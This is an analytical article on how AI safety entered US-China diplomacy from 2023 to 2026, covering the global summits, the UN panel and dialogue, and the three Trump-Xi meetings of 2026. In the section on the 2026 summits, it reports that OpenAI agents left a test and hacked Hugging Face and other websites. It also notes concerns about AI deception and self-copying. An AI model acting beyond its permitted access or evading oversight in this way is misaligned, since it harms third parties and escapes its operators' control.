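# AI Safety in International Diplomacy, Public Anxiety and State Security

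## Background: AI risks, security and kinds of agreement

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), above all from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For years it was mainly a concern of researchers, companies and technical agencies. In 2026 the heads of the two states whose companies build nearly all of the strongest models discussed it in their talks.

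US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Washington in September, the presidents agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After returning from Shenzhen in November, Trump told journalists that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He had rejected global regulation of AI a day earlier, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few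 results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when negotiations on them would start.

These events may be the start of something like arms control, or only a polite gesture that two leaders add to meetings about tariffs and Taiwan. Choosing between these readings depends on which dangers the leaders have in mind, what happens when a government calls a danger a security threat, and how firmly anyone has committed to anything.

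### Four groups of risk

The word "safety" covers at least four kinds of risk, and officials who agree that AI must be safe may be thinking of different ones.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Rival governments can discuss it fairly comfortably when the culprit is a third party. Brookings reported that after the Beijing summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". That phrase does not cover the two states' own hackers. A government might worry most about an attack on its power grid, while a citizen might worry more about a scam that uses a relative's cloned voice.

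Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In Shenzhen, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). People disagree about how likely loss of control is, and part of the dispute concerns unstated premises, which *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) tries to identify. A government that expects to win the AI race might fear losing its lead more than losing control, while a citizen gains less from the lead and would share fully in the disaster.

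Military accident or escalation is the danger that AI in weapons or command systems misreads a situation, or shortens decision time so much that officers cannot step in. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The scope of that agreement depends heavily on what counts as "major". Defence ministries have reason to rank this group of risks near the top, while most citizens probably give it little thought until a crisis is under way.

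Harm to social or political order is the least precisely defined of the four categories. It includes mass unemployment and large amounts of false information, and a ruling party may also count true information that weakens its authority. Governments and citizens can disagree most about its ranking, because citizens may include the government's own use of AI for surveillance or censorship.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure how far official usage differs. They collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared within fifteen words of each other. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that the two terms appear together no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they appear only together. In the European texts, "safety" was most strongly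 associated with "health" (0.52), a term from product regulation. In the American texts, it was most strongly associated with "robustness" (0.38), an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working under strain. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24).

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three jurisdictions use the same vocabulary to govern different things, and that coordination fails more for this reason than because their values differ. Their numbers support a milder claim. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so some of the Chinese result comes from the language, and "stability" scored barely higher than "testing" (0.23). The American texts include an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. Two governments with different domestic rules can also fear the same cyberattack. Still, a diplomat learns little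 from hearing the other side endorse "AI safety" until someone specifies the risk.

Citizens' rankings bear on diplomacy too, since leaders bargain at home and abroad at once, a situation that political scientists call a two-level game.

### Securitization

Governments rank risks and also decide which ones to treat as matters of security. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard account of how that happens. It describes security as the result of an act of speech, somewhat as saying "I do" makes a marriage. Scholars had usually treated security as a fact about armies and borders.

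In securitization theory, a speaker with authority, typically a minister or a government, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. The threatened object is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the planet's climate. The speaker then claims the right to take an exceptional measure that ordinary rules would not allow. This is only an attempt, a "securitizing move", until a relevant audience accepts it. The audience may be the public or a small circle of legislators or generals. If it agrees, the issue leaves normal politics, where people argue over costs and accept compromises, and becomes a matter of urgency.

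Whether the threat is real is a separate question. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this with road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism but which societies accept as a fact of life, while terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and war.

Bessent's CNBC interview is an example from AI. The speaker was a cabinet member. The threat was "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he said attackers were already using in cyberattacks, and the threatened object, by implication, was the security of the United States. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, and he expected to see "proper chip restrictions" in place. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, to curb Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres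 outside China.

It is unclear whether the move succeeded. Its audience included other members of the cabinet, and KJZZ reported that one of them, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured selling American chips to China. The measure was also less exceptional than the theory requires, since the department extended a system of controls that already existed. On a strict reading of the 1998 book, the interview was therefore a securitizing move in support of fairly ordinary rule-making. Bessent also used it to present the agreement on military AI as having "nothing to do with competition", so he was describing China as the source of one AI danger and as a partner against another.

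That combination is common in American official language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 statements and documents from American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They found two ways of discussing AI as a security matter. Threat language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes conditions that might lead to harm, usually without an enemy, and calls for precautions such as monitoring and regulation. Risk passages were about three times as common as threat passages (1,135 to 383). The government documents date from the Biden years, so they are a poor guide to the Trump administration.

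Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also separate statements that AI endangers the nation from statements that it endangers humanity. This is probably the most important distinction for diplomacy. A government that sees a danger to the nation will readily treat a rival state as the threat, and its exceptional measures will tend to be restrictions on that rival, whereas it needs the rival's help against a danger to humanity. Both kinds of statement can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that competition between states can undercut the coordination that a global danger requires, and they would prefer governments to manage AI through ordinary risk regulation.

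An exceptional measure can be a decision not to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn choices that had several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". Regulation then looks like surrender, and the exceptional step is to leave the companies alone. A government can therefore securitize AI heavily and do very little about loss of control.

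Buzan and Wæver's school generally prefers to return issues to normal politics, because emergency powers escape legal control and are hard to take back. Critics, mostly thinking of climate change, have answered that some threats are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. Anyone who believes that losing control of AI could kill millions will find the same argument persuasive for AI. The disagreement depends on how probable the disaster is and whether ordinary legislation can move fast enough, and the study of speech acts cannot settle either question.

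### A ladder of commitment

Security language can bring two governments closer or divide them, and the promises they then make each other vary widely in firmness. The table ranks the forms a promise can take by how hard each is to abandon.

| Rung | What exists | How a government gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda item | Officials plan to discuss AI, or do so | Leaves it off the next agenda |
| Line in one side's readout | One government records an understanding in its own summary of the meeting | Never confirms the other side's version |
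| Joint statement | Both governments publish the same words | Stops repeating them |
| Standing channel | Offices on both sides can reach each other between summits | Stops answering |
| Binding agreement | Both governments accept a text as a legal obligation | Withdraws formally or breaks it openly |
| Verified agreement | Each side can also check that the other complies | Withdraws, or cheats and risks detection |

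The May summit shows why one side's readout, a government's own written summary of a meeting, is weak evidence of what was agreed. China announced a dialogue on AI as a result of the summit, but the United States had announced nothing similar when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting covers beef, soybeans, rare earths and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts as a whole and called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity".

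In September both governments reported the agreement on AI incidents, each in its own document. Matching readouts are firmer than a single one because neither side can later deny the understanding, but each can still interpret its own wording as it likes. On nuclear war, by contrast, there is a joint text. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, released a declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

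The channel for AI incidents would be one level higher, once it works. About six weeks after the September announcement, Bessent was still describing it as something a dialogue in Shenzhen would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The upper levels have familiar examples outside AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its members but has no inspection system, whereas the 1987 Soviet-American treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

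An agreement's place on the ladder describes only its form. A phone line that officers answer may prevent more harm than a treaty on a trivial point, and a firm promise to exchange warnings leaves both sides free to build whatever they want. When the two governments announced their September agreements, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

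### Signs that AI safety has become a matter of diplomacy

Five kinds of evidence would show that AI safety has become a regular part of relations between the two states: it comes up at repeated meetings, named officials handle it, it appears in written texts, it has a budget or staff, and engagement on it continues through a quarrel.

Repetition is the easiest to find and to overrate, since leaders mention whatever is in the news. It means more when a meeting continues work that an earlier one left unfinished. There are some signs of this in 2026. Two months after the Beijing summit, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described preparations for AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, and the September fact sheet set a November deadline for the next exchange.

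Named officials matter because a subject that no one is responsible for gets dropped between summits. An analysis that Fudan University published after the Beijing meeting cited a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI, though the teams were not yet final. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps, but they can also treat a safety question as something to exchange for chips.

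A written text establishes what the parties promised. The public learned of the "joint guardrails" and the rule on military operations from American officials speaking to journalists, and the White House had not released its own readout of the Shenzhen meeting when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Budgets and staff are harder to observe than public statements, but much harder to fake. A government that pays interpreters and duty officers to answer an incident line overnight shows more commitment than one that praises the line in a speech. In the passage on AI that The Korea Times quoted from the September fact sheet, the White House gave a month for the next exchange but did not name an office.

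Surviving a quarrel is the most telling sign, and 2026 offered a modest test. The new chip controls came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The presidents met anyway, and Xi still raised AI safety. But CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese readout, so the leaders may have got through the quarrel by not discussing it. A harder test would be a confrontation over Taiwan, or a damaging cyberattack that one government blamed on the other's AI models. Officials would then have the strongest reasons both to use the incident line and to cut it.

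## International meetings on AI safety since 2023

Dozens of governments had been discussing AI safety at large conferences for more than two years before the American and Chinese presidents took it up in 2026. Most of these conferences ended with a public text that shows what each government promised. Nearly all the promises were voluntary, and the organisers of the global summits dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first meeting.

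### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined its declaration. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identifies two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and states that the resulting harm could be catastrophic.

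The signatories' commitments were much weaker than their description of the risks. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop "respective" national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text, once directly before the verb "act". A signatory could do almost nothing without breaking a promise. The declaration still matters to later diplomacy because the United States and China both accepted in writing that advanced AI might be hard to control.

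On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, went further and agreed on a plan with developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to promote tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. They would share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. They described their partners as governments with "aligned interests", which helps to explain who took part.

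Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same session to test the next generation of models. The institute was probably the summit's most solid result, since it had staff and money. Six months later, the UK government said in a press release that the initial funding was £100 million and that the United States, Japan and Singapore had since created their own institutes.

The next meeting, in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its name and was called the AI Seoul Summit, but safety remained one of its three themes, along with innovation and inclusivity. Leaders from the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley signed the main declaration. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the most specific account of severe risk from any of the summits. Both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration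 by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers identified two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to nonstate actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would count as severe without added safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. Their agreement contains the summits' most detailed passage on loss of control. Chinese officials attended the meeting, but China was not part of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

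In Seoul, sixteen companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set their own risk thresholds with input from governments and the safety institutes. Many of them kept the promise, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that broke them would have faced little more than embarrassment.

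Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote investment. According to CSIS, the summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while the British meeting was capped at 100 people. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform, set up observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and give more attention to its environmental impact. CSIS listed no severe-risk thresholds among the results, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by then.

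China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and described safety as the theme of an earlier conference, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*.

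The declaration contained very few duties, so it is hard to attribute these refusals to the burden of signing. Its vague text still failed to attract the country with the most frontier developers, and disappointed people who wanted more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign because the text was too vague. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

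Three days after the Paris meeting closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as weapons development, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

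The evidence suggests that British officials were still concerned about loss of control after the institute was renamed. Kyle said that its work would not change. A written statement to Parliament ten days later, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with both. Ministers may have found "security" easier to defend in a month when the American vice president was mocking "safety". The US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025, when it renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

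The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States and Britain returned to the list of signatories, which also included China and Russia. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 names, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia) gives 91. The counts probably differ because governments kept joining.

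The declaration mostly concerns access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", the participants recognised industry-led measures and a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks. They did not mention frontier AI or loss of control.

| Summit | Official name | Who joined | Who stayed out | Firmest undertaking on frontier risk |
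|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of those attending | Study the risks together and meet again |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | Try to propose severe-risk thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | 61 countries and blocs, including China | US, UK | None |
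| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 89 countries and organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Few large states | None |

The content of the four main texts changed between 2023 and 2026, but all four are joint statements and carry the same level of commitment. Only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have the support of both the United States and China.

### The United Nations and a Chinese alternative

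The United Nations offered a permanent timetable, which the summits lacked. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an August resolution, set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual summary of existing research must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule.

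The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year, and its output is a summary by two co-chairs. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI and gives them no budget of their own. The UN secretariat supports them from existing resources, and governments and private donors can contribute voluntarily. The process is close to a standing channel because it recurs without anyone having to call a new meeting, but an official could not use it to send an urgent warning about an AI system to a counterpart in another country.

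The UN General Assembly passed the resolution without a vote, according to its records. In February 2026, however, it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to a United Nations account of the session. Inquirer Plus reported that the American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and also objected to how the UN had chosen the panel. Since the panel can only summarise research, the objection seems to have been to the UN as a place for governing AI, more than to anything the panel could do.

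The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its members said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence to act well, but that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

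The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian diplomat, had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the UN in 1945.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these clearly covers the catastrophic harm that Bengio warned about.

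Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in consultations before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and run AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The submissions are not a representative sample of public opinion, and governments that put capacity-building first may also worry about safety. Still, the difference suggests that safety lost ground at the UN partly because many governments wanted capacity-building more.

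The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, proposed in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the co-chairs use the panel's findings to structure those talks. That would give the panel's work on extreme risks a better chance of reaching negotiators than it had in Geneva.

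China has supported the UN process while proposing a separate body. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Chinese officials named Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Xi promoted the plan on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea, after Trump had left the country. The proposal appealed to the governments that ask for help building AI capacity, since Li warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves.

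In 2025, Li and Xi invited countries to join a new organisation, and an invitation is the weakest form of international commitment. Founding members could turn it into a binding agreement by accepting a charter as law, but the charter might oblige them only to attend meetings and pay their dues. An organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai would also be unlikely to attract a government that had voted against a UN panel because of authoritarian influence.

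### Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2025

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Press reports beforehand had raised the possibility of a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. On AI, the presidents agreed only that their officials would hold talks about the risks of advanced systems. Both governments recorded this in their readouts.

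American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation consisted largely of technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while a diplomat in charge of North American affairs led the Chinese side. The two delegations had probably come to discuss different things. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

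The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN in 2024, where the subject was less sensitive. China co-sponsored an American General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI systems in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on AI capacity-building in July.

The most important result of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi held their last meeting before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published the statement in its own readout, with wording so similar that it ranks just below a joint statement. Neither side accepted a legal obligation or any form of verification.

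Sceptics can fairly say that neither government gave up anything by agreeing to the Lima statement. The United States already had a policy of keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions, and no Chinese leader would be eager to hand such a decision to a machine. The wording also leaves out most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Officers could use AI to interpret radar signals, recommend targets or estimate how long they have to respond, and a human who approved a launch because of a false warning would still have been in control of the decision.

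In the agreement's favour, China made this commitment within months of an American arms control official publicly inviting China and Russia to do so in May 2024. The agreement also lasted beyond the administration that made it. When Trump was preparing to visit Beijing in May 2026, Deccan Herald still listed it among the limits on advanced technology that the United States and China had agreed to.

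Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. They mainly discussed trade and agreed that the United States would lower tariffs, while China would pause its restrictions on rare earth exports and buy soybeans. According to the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases as promising areas for cooperation. The White House fact sheet did not mention AI safety.

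AI came up in Busan, but neither government's account shows that Trump and Xi discussed its dangers. Xi's remark appears in only one side's readout and was about cooperation in general. A May 2026 Deccan Herald report supports this reading, describing Trump's plan to put AI at the forefront of talks with Xi as a first.

### Wide signatures and weak duties

If a broad meeting agreed to limit frontier AI, the limit would mainly affect the United States and China, and most other signatories would give up little. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that these two countries have strong reasons to avoid enforceable limits. The American government does not want an international agreement to constrain its industry, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models. Many developing countries depend on one of the two for technology and put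 access ahead of strict rules, which fits the priorities governments expressed to the UN.

The UN tries to work by consensus, and Chatham House warns that this tends to reduce a text to what its least willing participant will accept. Governments also know much less than the companies they would regulate. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, less than major laboratories spend in a week.

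Broad participation cannot fully explain the later change in the summits' focus, because twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed at Bletchley that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The change was also due in large part to the hosts, who emphasized investment at the Paris summit and development at the New Delhi summit, and to the new administration in Washington. A broad meeting can apparently agree on a serious description of the danger if its host insists on one, but none of the summits has shown that such a meeting can also agree on duties.

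Attention moved to the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, for practical reasons. They can bargain over frontier models without needing the agreement of more than eighty other governments. They can also discuss weapons, which the broad forums exclude. The UN resolution covers only civilian AI, and so does the Paris statement, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which says the earlier summits had the same limit. By the spring of 2026 officials also had a specific danger to discuss. According to Deccan Herald, White House officials said that systems such as Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, made a line of communication with China essential.

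Talks between only the United States and China do not remove the obstacles that Chatham House describes. China would be no more willing to open its models to American inspectors than to international ones, and the American government would still want to protect its companies' lead. The two governments can more easily reach agreements that require no inspection, such as a promise to warn each other or a pledge like the one in Lima.

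Chatham House expects that a substantive system of rules may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction has become clearly worse than coordination. Countries other than the United States and China would have little control over that crisis but could suffer from it just as badly. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they take no part in bilateral meetings between the United States and China.

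## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in general terms for years. In 2026, two events gave them specific dangers to discuss, and Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Officials announced more about AI in the autumn than in the spring, but the two governments rarely announced the same thing.

### Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face

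In April 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Engineers could use it to find and repair flaws in the systems that run a power grid, but attackers could use the same flaws to shut the grid down. White House officials saw Mythos as a reason to talk to Beijing.

Chinese officials at first saw the model's reputation as American hype or a pretext for denying China access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By May, Lee wrote, officials were more worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed.

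So Mythos alarmed the two governments for different reasons. American officials wanted to keep such models out of the wrong hands, and Chinese officials suspected that this included China's. Anthropic's restricted release, which seemed a precaution to Washington, seemed part of the problem to Beijing. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested in the same forum that Washington should at least consider letting China benefit from these tools for defence. Neither government took up the idea in its account of the September summit.

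The second event came in July, when OpenAI agents left a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web or running programs. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

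An attack that no person ordered is awkward for diplomats because the victim will at first suspect that someone did order it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

Mythos appeared before the Beijing summit, where officials discussed keeping strong models from hostile users. The Hugging Face attack came before the Washington summit, where they agreed on a way to report incidents. This timing is consistent with the two events having influenced the talks, but neither government mentioned Mythos or OpenAI in its September text, and Xi had already proposed cooperation on AI in Busan in 2025. The events probably sped up talks that would have taken place in some form anyway.

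### Beijing, May

Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The weeks of alarm over Mythos had raised expectations for what they would agree about AI.

On 17 May the White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). None of its ten points concerns AI or "super intelligence". They cover purchases, minerals, Iran, North Korea and two new boards for trade and investment. The point closest to AI is China's commitment to address shortages of rare earths, which high-tech industry needs.

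The evidence that the two governments agreed in May to talk about AI therefore comes from the Chinese foreign ministry and Bessent's promise of a "protocol".

There are several possible reasons for the gap. The White House put half of its ten points under the heading "Delivering for American workers, farmers, and industry", where a line about AI safety would have looked out of place. Trump, who opposes regulating the AI industry, may not have wanted to advertise talks about AI's dangers. The simplest explanation is that officials had not yet settled anything. Bessent described the protocol as still to come, and the first formal exchange on AI was four months away.

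The White House reported that both presidents agreed that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon" and confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Both governments described their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials had promoted and the White House adopted with small changes.

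Most analysts thought the summit achieved little. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. In the DigiChina forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, but thought the two new boards might matter more than the purchases because they gave the governments a place to settle disputes before either side surprised the other. Regular meetings between economic officials turned out to matter for AI too, because those officials took charge of it.

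At the state dinner in Beijing, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS expected the two to meet four times that year. CSIS thought Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and buy time. Frequent meetings served that purpose, and also gave officials a deadline for having something to announce.

### Washington, September

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI before Xi reached the White House, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Fakti.bg's *US and China discuss tariffs ahead of Trump–Xi meeting* (2026) dates that round to 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

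The ministry gave no details of the discussion. The English report of its briefing, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), adds only that China would stay in close touch with the US through the same trade mechanism. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that the teams exchanged views on the risks and public benefits of AI, agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents, and planned another round before the end of the year. By that account, the presidents approved what their trade negotiators had prepared.

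The choice of negotiators was a change from Geneva in 2024, where the Americans had sent technology specialists. He Lifeng and Bessent had similar portfolios and met often, but neither was an AI expert, and the commerce ministry did not name any experts who might have joined them.

Public statements just before the meeting did not match. On 20 September Bessent said that the governments were discussing ways to warn each other about AI incidents that endangered national security, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). On the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

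Xi took a rather different tone that morning, saying that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and to keep it always under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) portrayed Xi as urging safeguards that day and Trump as resisting curbs.

That contrast is partly fair, but Trump's claim about China had some basis. In the weeks before the summit, American AI executives had been urging one another to slow down for the sake of public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, WVIA reported. Xi wanted AI under human control, but his government did not accept that this required slower development.

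#### Two texts from one summit

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. About six hours later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua issued a bulletin on the AI agreements, *Urgent* (2026). China's full list of outcomes followed and appears in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The table compares these texts and adds public statements by Xi and his foreign minister. It takes the White House wording from a reprint, Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

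| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Established; next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed; next round in November |
| AI incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing; the text says "artificial intelligence" |
| Misuse of AI | Nothing | Leaders agreed to prevent it jointly |
| Human control of AI | Nothing | In Xi's remarks, but not in the list of outcomes |
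| Military crisis communication | Nothing | Armed forces to sign a memorandum as soon as possible |
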